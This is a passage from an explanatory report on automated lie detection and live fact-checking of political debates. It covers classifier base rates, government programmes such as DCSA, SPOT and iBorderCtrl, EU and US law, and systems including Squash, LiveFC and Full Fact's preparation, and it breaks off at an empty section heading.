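A live broadcast could also show no rating. In the debate with 20 lies in 100 statements, a system that was right 74.4% of the time on both lies and truths would flag about 15 lies and 20 honest statements, so 42% of its flags would be correct. Calling every statement honest would be right 80% of the time. Loconte and colleagues found the same problem in lopsided collections of statements. Where one answer was correct for 90% of the statements, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy.

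### From test statements to political speech

Of the reports, 42% covered fake reviews and another 16% covered accounts of past experiences. Political speech is much rarer in this research. According to *DeceptionX* (2026), POLLY, a collection of public speech, has only 146 clips, half of them deceptive. Without a large test on politicians, the best available approach is to ask whether the signs these models use would also appear in political speech.

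Detail is one of the best-supported signs of truthfulness, because people who lived through an event can usually describe more of it than people who invent one. This sign is weaker in prepared remarks, because if a speechwriter supplies the dates, names and percentages, a false claim can be as detailed as a true one, and the wording reflects the speechwriter's work more than the speaker's memory. Rewording can also defeat a detector. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting statements reduced a text classifier's accuracy to about chance.

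Repeated talking points are even harder to judge. Two party spokespeople might both say, word for word, "Violent crime has doubled in this city," when one believes it and the other has seen the police warning about the figures. A system that uses only the wording has to give both the same score. Video and sound could in principle distinguish them, but someone delivering a line for the fiftieth time may show little sign of strain even if they don't believe it.

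A perfect lie detector would not flag the first spokesperson's sincere mistake, and viewers might then assume the crime figure was right. To score lie detection properly, researchers need to know what the speaker knew. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) could determine this in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* by using recordings of the game Werewolf, where the rules and each player's secret moves determine what that player knows. They counted a statement as false only if it contradicted what the speaker knew at that moment, and they counted guesses, opinions and questions as neutral.

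Most of what the players said was neutral. On the statements that were true or false, GPT-5 mini gave the right label only 10% of the time with novice players and 12% with experienced ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 26% and 29% of the time. Guessing between "true" and "false" would have been right about half the time, so the models must often have answered "neutral". In a live rating, wrongly answering "neutral" is safer than making a false accusation, but it leaves most lies unmarked. Debates also contain many promises, opinions and attacks, which a system would have to set aside. Politics also has no equivalent of the game's record of who knew what.

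Political lies may also be small parts of mostly true statements. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked more than 1,000 people to write an honest account of a personal experience, and then a version with lies that would get them some advantage. For example, people exaggerated their experience for a job interview or the damage from a car accident. On average, about two thirds of the deceptive version was true, and the false parts drew largely on the writer's own past. A language model trained on these accounts told the two versions apart 64% of the time.

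These accounts were at least 3,000 characters long, which would take several minutes to read aloud, so a short debate answer would give a model much less text to judge. A single rating would also be hard to interpret when an answer mixes true and false claims. If a mayor says truthfully that she hired 200 police officers and opened two new stations, but falsely that crime fell every year, flagging the whole answer as a lie also casts doubt on the true claims.

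Most collections also have no label for misleading with true statements. Bian and colleagues therefore sorted their film and game clips into six types, including full disclosure, selective withholding, evasion and fabrication. On a two-way split between behaviour that fits truthful communication and behaviour that doesn't, training raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 59% to 73%. But most film clips were in the truthful group and most game clips were in the other. Labelling every film clip truthful and every game clip untruthful would be right for 74% of the whole collection, so the model may have learned in part to tell films from games.

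Training reduced the share of selective withholding clips that the model identified from 47% to 16%. A candidate who truthfully says that crime fell last year, but leaves out that it had doubled in the three years before, is withholding in this sense. Bian and colleagues class withholding as truthful, so even a correct two-way rating would count that answer as truthful.

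## The Pentagon's AI polygraph project and the law on lie detection

Governments have tried lie detection on their own employees, airline passengers and travellers at borders. Auditors, courts and reporters have since examined several of these programmes, leaving a public record of how officials chose their methods and how well they tested them. The most recent case is at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the part of the Pentagon that vets people who hold or want US security clearances.

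### What DCSA was developing

Sternstein (2026) reported in Defense News that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. The article, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, drew on declassified presentation slides and earlier Defense Department statements. The tools on the slides included models that scan spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech".

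On September 30, after Defense News asked about criticism of these plans, DCSA emailed a statement on its "Modernizing Polygraph" project. The agency said its active research did not involve generative AI, large language models, micro-expressions, voice analysis or facial action coding, a method of recording which muscles move in a face. It added that it would keep watching these technologies in case they became useful later.

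DCSA did not mention other kinds of AI for finding deceptive language. Such software need not be generative or a large language model, and many of the programs that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were neither. Ruling out voice analysis also leaves open the use of software that transcribes an interview and examines only the words. DCSA's statement is therefore consistent with either stopping this work or continuing it.

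National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that scanning speech, voices and faces for deception has no scientific backing, would compound errors, and might violate civil liberties in a field where people already have few. The first objection fits the test results for faces, voices and wording. Errors could compound if examiners treated each tool as a separate reason for doubt. If a polygraph and three AI tools each wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants, and their errors were unrelated, treating a single flag as grounds for suspicion would put about 34% of honest applicants under suspicion. Requiring all four to agree would nearly eliminate false accusations but would probably let most liars through.

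DCSA researchers have also tested EyeDetect, a product of the Utah company Converus, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. Infrared cameras record a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen, and software turns the recording into a credibility score. Tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency gave mixed results, but DCSA's researchers then commissioned a government-owned algorithm, and Congress added $3 million in fiscal 2023. The fiscal 2026 budget documents still mention collecting data but list no new funding.

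A Converus representative told The Intercept (2023) that a study of more than 300 people had found no significant difference between eye responses in the laboratory and in the field. That addresses a weakness of lie detectors, which often do worse in unfamiliar settings, but it does not show how many honest people the system wrongly flags in the laboratory or the field. DCSA told Biometric Update that it evaluates new technologies rigorously and will give its results to decision makers. As of 2025, the government's directives on security clearances did not authorise officials to use eye measurements or deception scores as evidence.

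JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, has reviewed several ways to measure bodily changes remotely, including radar, thermal imaging and eye tracking. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), it found most of them unproven for detecting deception and none mature. It also called voice stress analysis "useless." The polygraph did well above chance on questions about a specific incident, but JASON considered it of no value for screening or remote testing. Scoring a politician from a broadcast is remote testing, and a debate on a dozen subjects looks more like screening than like questions about one incident.

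### Reading passengers' behaviour at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had already spent heavily on a similar idea that used human judgement instead of software. Under its SPOT programme (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), which began in fiscal 2007, officers watched passengers for signs of bad intent and sent some for extra screening. The officers had a list of 94 signs, including micro-expressions, according to The Skeptic.

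*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded that the available evidence did not support using behaviour to identify dangerous passengers. TSA had spent about $900 million on this method by then. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the behavioural signs were subjective, and the share of passengers that officers referred for screening varied significantly between airports.

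The government did have one study in its favour. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security reported that SPOT was better than random selection at finding high-risk passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents. Random selection is a sensible comparison, but the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have examined them differently. The researchers also added 18 airports more than seven months after they started collecting data, when the mix of passengers may have changed. GAO therefore judged the results inconclusive. A trial of a debate lie detector would have a similar weakness if the people deciding which statements were lies could see the system's scores.

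Congress later withheld $25 million from TSA until it submitted evidence for its methods. TSA cut the list to 36 signs and in 2017 sent the auditors 178 sources to support them. The auditors found that 175 of the sources gave no valid evidence for any specific sign, and that the other three supported only 8 of the 36. TSA ended the programme in fiscal 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff into ordinary screening.

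### A virtual guard at the EU's borders

iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 on €4.5 million of EU money, would have automated the judging. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions at home, in front of a webcam, while software looked for lies in small movements of the face and body. A human guard at the border would then see a risk score based partly on the result.

The lie detector came from Silent Talker, developed at Manchester Metropolitan University, one of the project's partners. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, quotes the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer on Silent Talker's record in its profile *iBorderCtrl*. The published tests reported high accuracy but used fewer than 40 people, most of them white Europeans. Suchotzki and Gamer found no sign of a larger, independent test before the EU funded the project.

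Border officers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece helped run pilots in two phases. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the official project summary, mentions "very interesting and promising results" but gives neither the number of participants nor an error rate. The European Commission said in *Parliamentary question* (2020) that the trials described in the media had involved only project staff. A reporter for The Intercept (2019) also took the test and was falsely accused of lying. The reporter saw the result only after requesting it under European privacy law, and travellers would not usually see theirs.

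The lack of any count of errors is more serious than the small samples. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who sued for the project's documents, writes in *iBorderCtrl* that the responsible EU commissioner had to admit the project never measured its error rate. It also did not measure how many people the system classed as possible liars, or whether it made more mistakes with some groups than others. Without those figures, nobody can estimate how many honest travellers it would have flagged.

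In January 2019 the EU's Research Executive Agency gave Patrick Breyer some of the documents on iBorderCtrl and refused the rest, according to the law firm De Bandt. He sued that March. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the public could see the project's general discussions of whether lie detection is reliable, ethical and legal. To protect commercial interests, it let the agency withhold information about iBorderCtrl's own technology, including its false positives and risk of discrimination. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in September 2023. Breyer says the court also held that only the "tools and technologies" from such a project can count as trade secrets.

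The 2021 ruling noted that participants must publish a scientific report within four years, according to Biometric Update. But more than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not get the documents describing the pilots and their results. The public would be even less likely to learn the error rate of a private lie-scoring app, because freedom-of-information rules generally cover public bodies.

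The EU has since funded related research. Bonini (2026), in *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*, reports a complaint by a Dutch member of the European Parliament about a tool from the research institute TNO and the company Vicarvision. The tool looks for signs such as blinking, leaning, hand movements and the way a person laughs. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, replied that funding research does not mean deploying its results, and that the work had helped show the technology's limits.

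### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice, so the definition doesn't cover software that judges honesty from a transcript alone.

A lie score based on a speaker's face probably falls within the definition, because lying involves an intention to mislead. But the examples in the Act's preamble are all emotions, such as anger, shame and contempt, and the Act lists polygraphs separately from emotion recognition. A developer could argue that its software estimates honesty, which is neither an emotion nor an intention. That argument would be weaker for systems like those in the SVC contests, which measured emotional expression as a step towards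 the lie score.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Telling people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them, with an exception for criminal investigations | August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | Systems outside the ban, whoever uses them | December 2027 |
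| High-risk duties for polygraphs and similar tools | Police, and migration, asylum and border authorities | December 2027 |

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

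The preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which makes the systems unreliable, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be analysing. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a border guard questioning a migrant, but the ban does not cover borders. AlgorithmWatch suspects that lawmakers wanted to keep systems like iBorderCtrl usable. That is a guess, but the project did plan to influence the law. The Commission released the project's communications plan with parts blacked out, which Patrick Breyer had restored. In the plan, the partners acknowledged that lie detection at borders would need a legal basis, and they intended to promote such reforms among members of Parliament, the Commission and border authorities.

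### Employers' lie detectors in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on inferring emotions or intentions from a face. The closest is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from asking workers or job applicants to take a lie detector test, or from punishing those who refuse. The Act defines lie detectors to include voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. It probably also covers software that scores faces, although Congress wrote it with the machines of the 1980s in mind. MIT Technology Review reports that AI lie detectors have begun to appear in private job interviews.

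The law has several exceptions. An employer investigating a specific theft or similar loss may ask a worker it reasonably suspects to take a polygraph, but not any other lie detector test. Some security and drug companies may also polygraph certain applicants. Government employers are exempt altogether, so the law does not limit DCSA.

US courts usually exclude polygraph results, and in 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on them in military trials. Federal agencies still use polygraphs for security clearances, according to NewsNation's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*. The Pentagon reportedly polygraphed some senior officers and civilian employees in 2026 while looking for the source of leaks about munitions stocks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages*.

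### Lie scores on a debate broadcast

Suppose a television channel shows a lie score next to each candidate's face during a debate. The EU AI Act's polygraph category would not apply, because it covers only police and border or migration authorities. The workplace ban probably wouldn't apply either, since the candidates do not work for the channel. But the Act does not define "workplace", and the moderator is at work in the studio. A parliament that scored its own members during a session would come closer to falling under the ban.

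If a lie score counts as emotion recognition, the channel would have to tell the candidates about the system. This duty does not require the channel to get their consent or to tell viewers how often the scores are wrong. From December 2027 the software would also be classed as high-risk. Developers can avoid that category by showing that a system poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as an automatic score of someone's honesty probably does.

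The Act also applies to a developer outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so an American app could be covered. A viewer who points the app at a television at home has no duties, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. Someone who streams the scores to thousands of followers and earns money from it probably can't rely on that exemption.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 would stop most US channels from using lie-detection software on their own presenters, but not on a visiting politician. State privacy laws might be an obstacle. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, but courts have disagreed about whether this covers scans that cannot identify the person. Elsewhere, a candidate whom the software wrongly rated as lying might have to rely on defamation law.

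## Checking a live debate claim by claim

A channel that rates a candidate's claims from the transcript alone stays outside the EU's rules on emotion recognition, and it can check those claims against evidence. The hard part is doing this while the candidates are still talking. Fact-checkers and engineers have worked on this since at least 2016, and a team at Duke University has published an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

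### Pop-ups over a debate

Soon after Bill Adair started PolitiFact in 2007, readers asked to see its verdicts pop up on live television. Adair's group at Duke, the Reporters' Lab, later tried the idea on a presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in October 2016. *Lessons from our first experiment with pop-up fact-checking* (Adair, 2016) describes FactPopUp, a browser extension that more than 380 people tested during the debate.

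Aaron Sharockman, a PolitiFact editor, matched claims by hand to verdicts the site had already published and tweeted the links. The extension showed each tweet as a small notice over NBC's livestream. Viewers saw 29 notices, with messages such as "Trump said Clinton would double taxes for Americans. False." The notices seemed fast partly because the stream ran slightly behind the debate. On Macs, they opened in the top right corner, where they sometimes covered Clinton's face.

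Duke's next system, Squash, replaced the editor with software. *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) explains how it worked. Squash sent the audio of a speech to Google Cloud, which transcribed it. An algorithm called ClaimBuster discarded the sentences that made no factual claim, and Squash compared the rest with a database of published fact-checks. When it found a match, a summary of that fact-check appeared on the screen. The software ran so fast that the team had to slow down the video.

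Squash often matched speech to irrelevant fact-checks. During the State of the Union address in February 2020, it displayed 14 fact-checks that were relevant to what the president had just said and 20 that were not, according to *Squash report card* (Adair, 2020). A year earlier, it had found only six relevant ones.

Some errors came from the transcript. When Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, told the 2020 Democratic convention about a storm that had hit the state, the software produced a sentence about armpit sweat. The matching also gave too much weight to single words. In the first test, it paired Trump's remark about men walking on the moon with a Washington Post article on road-building permits because both contained the word "years".

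Adair was most frustrated when nothing appeared. During a Joe Biden news conference, Squash found two matches in more than an hour, because nobody had published fact-checks on anything close to the other claims. The team thought it needed dozens of fact-checks on each candidate across a broad range of topics, and these didn't exist for state and local politicians.

Even a close match could mislead. The archive of published fact-checks includes PolitiFact's Mostly False rating of the South Bend claim. That claim shares almost every important word with the candidate's crime sentence, so a system like Squash might well display it. If violent crime had doubled in the candidate's own city, the pop-up would wrongly suggest that the candidate's claim was false. The team labelled its pop-ups "Related fact-check" because it couldn't guarantee that the old and new claims were the same. It also built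 a tool called Gardener, which let an editor choose the best match or reject them all.

Viewers who tried pop-up fact-checking mostly wanted more information than a television screen could hold. *Pop-up fact-checking moves online* (Mahone, 2020) draws on eight interviews, conversations in coffee shops and surveys of 100 people. The most common request was for the full fact-check. Some people wanted to pause the video, or to know whether other fact-checkers had reached the same conclusion. About three quarters preferred a display beneath the video to one beside it. In a separate experiment with 1,500 people, participants wanted to see ratings on the screen. One person wanted to be able to turn the display off, saying that "none of the fact-checkers are credible."

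Timing was also difficult. The team left each pop-up on the screen for 15 seconds so that people could read it, but in that time the candidates might make two more claims. In an exchange about immigration, viewers could not tell whether "False" referred to Biden or to Trump. When Adair's team ended the project in 2021, he concluded that a person still had to monitor anything that went on the screen.

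### The crime sentence, step by step

Newer systems search for evidence and produce their own verdicts, so they can rate a claim that no fact-checker has examined. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes an early one, developed with the company Factiverse. Any such system has to take roughly the same steps to check the candidate's sentence, "Violent crime has doubled in this city since my opponent became mayor."

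LiveFC first transcribes the audio with Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. Most small transcription errors do no harm, but if the word "violent" is dropped from a claim about violent crime, LiveFC will check the claim against figures for all crime, which may have followed a different trend.

Meanwhile, another program identifies who is speaking. Every half second it analyses the latest five seconds of sound, compares each voice with the ones it has stored, and adds a new speaker if none is close enough. This is hard in debates because candidates interrupt each other. The meaning of the crime sentence also depends on who said it. If the program credits the line to the mayor, "my opponent" refers to the challenger, who has never been mayor.

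A language model then rewrites the sentence to make sense on its own, replacing "this city" with the city's name and "my opponent" with the mayor's. If an earlier step misidentified the speaker, the mistake is now harder to spot, because the rewritten sentence reads well even with the wrong name.

Next, the system has to decide whether the claim is worth checking. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (Ivanov, Koychev and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 48 hours of American political speech, in which fact-checkers had checked 748 of 34,489 sentences, about 2%. The team's best program scored 38 out of 100 at ranking those sentences above the others, where 100 would mean they all came first.

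That score is low partly because the team counted a sentence as worth checking only if a fact-checker had checked it. In the 2016 vice-presidential debate, Tim Kaine called the Clinton Foundation one of the highest-rated charities in the world, then said that it provided AIDS drugs to about 11.5 million people. Both statements are checkable, but only the second counted. V and Setty gave their own program the easier task of sorting sentences into those worth checking and those not, and it sorted 90% of 100 test sentences correctly.

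LiveFC then breaks the claim into questions for a search engine. For the crime sentence, the questions might cover when the opponent became mayor, how many violent crimes the police recorded that year, and how many they recorded last year. If none of the questions covers whether the police had changed how they counted crimes, as they had in South Bend, the search is unlikely to turn up a warning like the FBI's.

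The system sends its questions to Google, Bing, Wikipedia and several other sources, and ranks the passages it finds. A model then decides whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, and the system adopts the majority verdict. Suppose the crime figures had doubled only because the police changed how they counted crimes. If five news stories repeated the figures and one page explained the change, the vote would be five to one for "supported".

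LiveFC labels every claim it checks either "supported" or "refuted", so it can't abstain. V and Setty planned to add a label for claims that are partly true. Finally, the system displays the claim next to the video, with its speaker, verdict and evidence.

### How errors build up

Checking a claim involves steps such as transcribing the sentence, identifying the speaker, choosing the claim, finding the evidence and reaching the verdict. Each step uses the output of the steps before it, so an early mistake can ruin a later one. If each of these five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In a debate with 50 checkable claims, about 11 would go wrong somewhere. For all five steps to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

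| Accuracy of each step | All five steps right | Claims out of 50 that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 20 |
| 95% | 77% | 11 |
| 99% | 95% | 2 |

The real result could be better than this estimate. Some transcription errors don't change the verdict. Others are so odd that a search finds nothing, as would presumably happen with armpit sweat in Iowa, and a system that can abstain then does so. Errors also tend to occur together. When two candidates shout at once, the system may get both the words and the speaker wrong, but the two errors spoil only one claim.

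The errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the system overlooks the crime sentence, viewers get no rating, as they would have without the system, but if it attributes a false claim to the wrong candidate, it publicly blames someone for a claim they never made.

A single large model could do the whole job from the audio, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably do it better than LiveFC's chain of small ones. The single model could still mishear a word or miss the FBI's warning, and it might be harder to tell which had happened unless the developers had it record a transcript, a speaker and its sources for every verdict.

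### LiveFC on the Biden–Trump debate

V and Setty tried LiveFC on the first US presidential debate of 2024, between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The debate lasted about 90 minutes, and LiveFC produced 691 verdicts, or about one every eight seconds. They say the system works "within seconds" but did not publish a measured delay.

V and Setty compared LiveFC's output with PolitiFact's checks of the same debate. LiveFC had picked out all 30 claims that PolitiFact examined, along with many others, some of which they later removed as too minor. They report an F1 score of 83.92 for its verdicts, averaged over supported and refuted claims. The lie-detection contests also used F1.

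Their four published scores, to two decimal places, match a test of 23 claims with 20 right answers. The other seven claims may have had ratings such as Half True that do not fit a choice between supported and refuted. The correct answer for 17 of the 23 was the same, almost certainly "refuted", so a system that called every claim false would have got 17 right, three fewer than LiveFC. Fact-checkers had picked the claims largely because they looked false.

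The system's verdicts were also modestly accurate on a separate set of claims from Factiverse's own records. The published accuracy of 73.7% matches 28 correct verdicts out of 38. Answering "supported" every time would have scored 68%, since 26 of the 38 claims were true.

The biggest reason for doubt is the number of claims that LiveFC disputed, which was 205 of Trump's and 170 of Biden's. ABC News' *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate*, an Associated Press report, gives the counts from several newsrooms:

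| Who checked | False claims by Trump | False claims by Biden |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | At least 30 | At least 9 |
| The New York Times | 20 | 0 |
| PolitiFact | 16 | 3 |
| Associated Press | 11 | 4 |
| LiveFC ("disputed") | 205 | 170 |

LiveFC counted 170 false claims by Biden in one evening, while four newsrooms found between none and nine. Some of the gap exists because journalists check only a fraction of what candidates say, and because the New York Times listed another 32 statements by the two men as misleading or lacking in context or evidence. Even so, 170 is hard to believe. LiveFC probably rated many claims "refuted" wrongly, perhaps because it had to choose that label whenever the evidence leaned slightly that way. The comparison with PolitiFact was unlikely to reveal this problem because it included only about six accurate claims.

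LiveFC ran on small, cheap models, so its results are a poor guide to what a 2026 system could do. In V and Setty's test on 38 claims, GPT-4 did worse than their own model, but it had only a short prompt and had not been trained on fact-checks. Better models should reduce most of these errors. They help less with claims that are only hours old, because the evidence is sparse and still changing, as Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) point out in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*.

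V and Setty present LiveFC as a tool to help fact-checkers, not replace them. They report that in a pilot during the June 2024 European Parliament election, it helped the Danish fact-checkers Tjekdet catch important claims they would otherwise have missed. A fact-checker who receives 691 verdicts can ignore the bad ones, but a viewer can't easily tell which ones are bad.

### Preparing the answers in advance

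Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses AI during live debates but leaves the verdicts to its staff. Its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025) describes how the editorial team covered the first televised debate of the 2024 general election, between Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer.

A live check normally takes at least four fact-checkers and sometimes as many as ten. One of them enters each checkable claim in a shared document, and several others look for evidence and add notes. At least two editors decide what to publish and review the text. AI tools provide a transcript and flag claims that Full Fact may have checked before, and the team deals with those claims first.

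Most of the research happens before the debate. Full Fact has found that politicians make new claims less often than many people think. During the 2024 campaign, more than a dozen staff and volunteers kept a running document of claims that might come up again, with a verdict and sources for each. By polling day it was 22,785 words long.

This approach would work well for the crime sentence. A challenger attacking the mayor's record has probably used the line for weeks, so a fact-checker could have spent an afternoon on the police figures, found the FBI's warning and written a careful verdict before the debate began. Like Squash, the method depends on politicians repeating themselves. But here a person decides whether the new sentence repeats the old claim, and would notice if it were about a different city.

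Sometimes the staff check a new claim on the spot. In 2022, Liz Truss told the Conservative party conference that she was the first prime minister to have gone to a comprehensive school. A fact-checker started contacting the schools of earlier prime ministers and found that Theresa May had been a pupil at hers after it became a comprehensive.

Checking a debate claim by claim takes staff, which limits how many events fact-checkers can cover. Full Fact published more than 20 posts during the hour-long Sunak–Starmer debate, and it doesn't always have enough staff to cover the events it would like to. Much of the automation that fact-checkers have built is meant to ease this shortage. *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) describes Claim Hunter, a tool from the Spanish site Newtral that transcribes speech and finds statements to check. Newtral's chief technology officer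 said it saved 90% of the time spent monitoring politicians, which reporters could use to publish more fact-checks.

### Automated verdicts in the 2026 campaign

Verum Signal, an American website, goes further and publishes automated ratings as events happen. In *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026), the company reports covering 25 debates for governor, Senate and other offices in 12 states between 30 September and 28 October. It rated 1,212 claims, an average of 48 per debate, and cited about three sources per claim. It covered most debates live and a few afterwards from recordings.

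The company checks speakers' names again after each debate and reviews flagged ratings. It changed 43 ratings during the season, or 3.5% of the total, and attached a public note to each. The 3.5% doesn't measure how many ratings were wrong, because a wrong rating that nobody flags stays up. People who followed a debate live would have seen the original rating, and many probably never saw the note.

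In November the company extended the service to press conferences, under rules that avoid several of the problems described above. According to Verum Signal's *Live press conferences, claim by claim*, the system names only listed officials, whom it calls principals, and checks only their claims. It shows reporters' questions for context but never checks them or names the reporters, and it ignores other speakers. This makes it less likely to attribute a claim to the wrong person. A reporter might ask, "Critics say violent crime has doubled. Is that true?", and a system without these rules could attribute the first sentence to the official.

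The company illustrates its verdicts with claims by a spokesperson for a fictional relief agency. The claim that food deliveries rose by a third is rated "supported", and the claim that every convoy reached its destination is rated "overstated" because several turned back. The claim that more than two million people have left the region is rated "not verifiable" because nobody has published an independent count. LiveFC would have had to label the last claim supported or refuted. The company says ratings usually appear in under a minute and that it doesn't score officials, though readers can still count the labels beside an official's name.

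The company published all of this on its own website. No broadcaster appears to have shown automated verdicts on air during the 2026 campaigns in the United States or Brazil, judging by English- and Portuguese-language coverage. PolitiFact and its partner, the television station WMTW, checked a Senate debate in Maine in real time, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. Verum Signal rated 63 claims from the same debate.

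In Brazil, the lack of live checks became a campaign issue. The presidential run-off candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro, debated on the Band network on 18 October. *Como funciona a checagem em tempo real cobrada por Lula* (2026), published by the left-wing news outlet Brasil de Fato, reports that false statements by Bolsonaro caused an outcry and that Lula demanded real-time checks in the next debate, on Globo. *Band poderia ter usado IA do Google para checar declarações no debate* (Fraga, 2026) argues that Band could have checked statements using AI from Google, with which it had a technology partnership.

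Globo relied on people instead, assigning more than 30 journalists from its fact-checking service to the debate on 23 October, according to Imirante's *Fato ou Fake vai checar falas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). Meio & Mensagem's *Debate na Globo tem checagem de fatos própria e de terceiros* (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa and other organisations also planned live checks. *Eleições* (Peduzzi, 2026) describes one by a group of journalists, researchers and media organisations. But Globo planned to publish its checks only online. Specialists told Reis that checking claims within a televised debate is complex (*Por que checagem ao vivo durante debate da Globo ocorrerá apenas na*, 2026).

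### Speed against accuracy

A rating that arrives even a minute late may confuse viewers. By then the mayor is probably answering the claim about crime, and a "False" label would appear under the mayor's face. Naming the speaker and quoting the claim would help, but viewers would have to read the longer label while listening to the reply.

A faster verdict leaves less time for research. Software can read far more web pages in a minute than a person can, so it should do better on claims that published statistics can settle. This doesn't help with Truss's claim about schools if checking it requires asking the schools. A system that has to respond within a minute will get such claims wrong unless it can withhold a rating and return to them later.

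A broadcaster could also delay the whole debate by a minute or two, so that each verdict appeared with the sentence it rates. FactPopUp benefited from a short delay of this kind by accident. But viewers would be slightly behind everyone following the debate on social media. If several of the 48 automated verdicts arrived together, a minute would also be too short for an editor to check them properly.

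Prepared answers avoid much of this trade-off because the slow work is already done and the system only has to recognise the claim. They help least with new claims, which may be the ones viewers most want checked.

### Should anyone correct candidates on air?

Journalists disagreed about live corrections long before software could supply them. Ahead of the 2016 debates, Chris Wallace of Fox News, one of the moderators, rejected the idea of judging the candidates' statements in real time. So did the former moderators Jim Lehrer and Bob Schieffer. NPR's *Do Fact Checks Matter?* reports that Lester Holt of NBC did correct some claims in the first debate, and that Trump stuck to positions that were easy to disprove.

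For the 2024 Biden–Trump debate, CNN had its moderators, Dana Bash and Jake Tapper, ask questions and leave the candidates to correct each other, the opposite of Holt's approach. One argument for this is that a moderator who keeps correcting a candidate becomes a participant in the debate. But it worked poorly that night because Biden, who disputed Trump's statements at least 10 times, often called them lies without giving the correct facts.

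A moderator also has time for only a few corrections and must choose which to make. By CNN's count, Trump made about three times as many false claims as Biden, so a moderator who applied the same standard to both men would have interrupted Trump far more often, and many of his supporters would have seen that as bias. Software could check every claim by the same rule, which would remove the moderator's discretion, but the corrections would still be uneven and developers would still choose the rule.

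Those who want live corrections argue that later ones reach too few people. Just under 48 million people watched the debate. CNN aired Daniel Dale's fact-check more than an hour after it ended, close to midnight on the East Coast. Dale and others had posted corrections online during the debate, but viewers had to look for them on a second screen. People who do that tend to know more about politics already. In a study that NPR cites, 46% of people with high political knowledge were very or extremely interested in reading a fact-check, compared with 24% of those with low knowledge. Medeiros (2026) made a similar case in Brazil in *Debates eleitorais precisam de checagem de fatos ao vivo*, arguing that false information should be challenged during the broadcast.

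This is a good argument for putting corrections on the main screen, but also the main reason to be careful about automating them. If an automated system wrongly rates the sentence about crime as false, the false accusation also reaches 48 million people, and the apology will probably reach fewer. Globo limits that damage by putting its live checks online, but it misses the viewers who never look there.

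Adair had spent years trying to build the automated version. After the CNN debate, he thought it was extraordinarily difficult to correct candidates on air and keep the conversation moving, but that complete silence went too far. He said a moderator should have stepped in, for instance, when Trump falsely claimed that Democrats supported killing live babies. He also said he had seen little interest from the networks in on-screen checks.

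Santa Clara University's *How ABC News Could Fix CNN's Mockery of the First Presidential Debate* proposed having 10 to 20 outside fact-checking teams help the moderators. The teams would work with the programme's producers, review claims together as the candidates made them, and submit their findings during the debate. An automated system could feed into the same process, since a fact-checker would see its mistakes before the public did. The fact-checker would need enough time to open the sources, because approving whatever the software suggests to keep up with the next claim adds very little protection.

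## Which mistakes cost more when claims are hours old

A team's prepared answers don't help with claims about something that happened the same afternoon. Suppose the police publish new crime figures at two o'clock, and at nine the candidate says, "Violent crime is up 12% since January." No fact-checker has examined the figures yet, and the first few news stories may all come from one press release. Software can estimate how likely the sentence is to be false, but someone has to weigh the harm each kind of mistake does and decide how sure the software must be before "False" appears on the screen.

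### How RealTiCheck weighs new evidence

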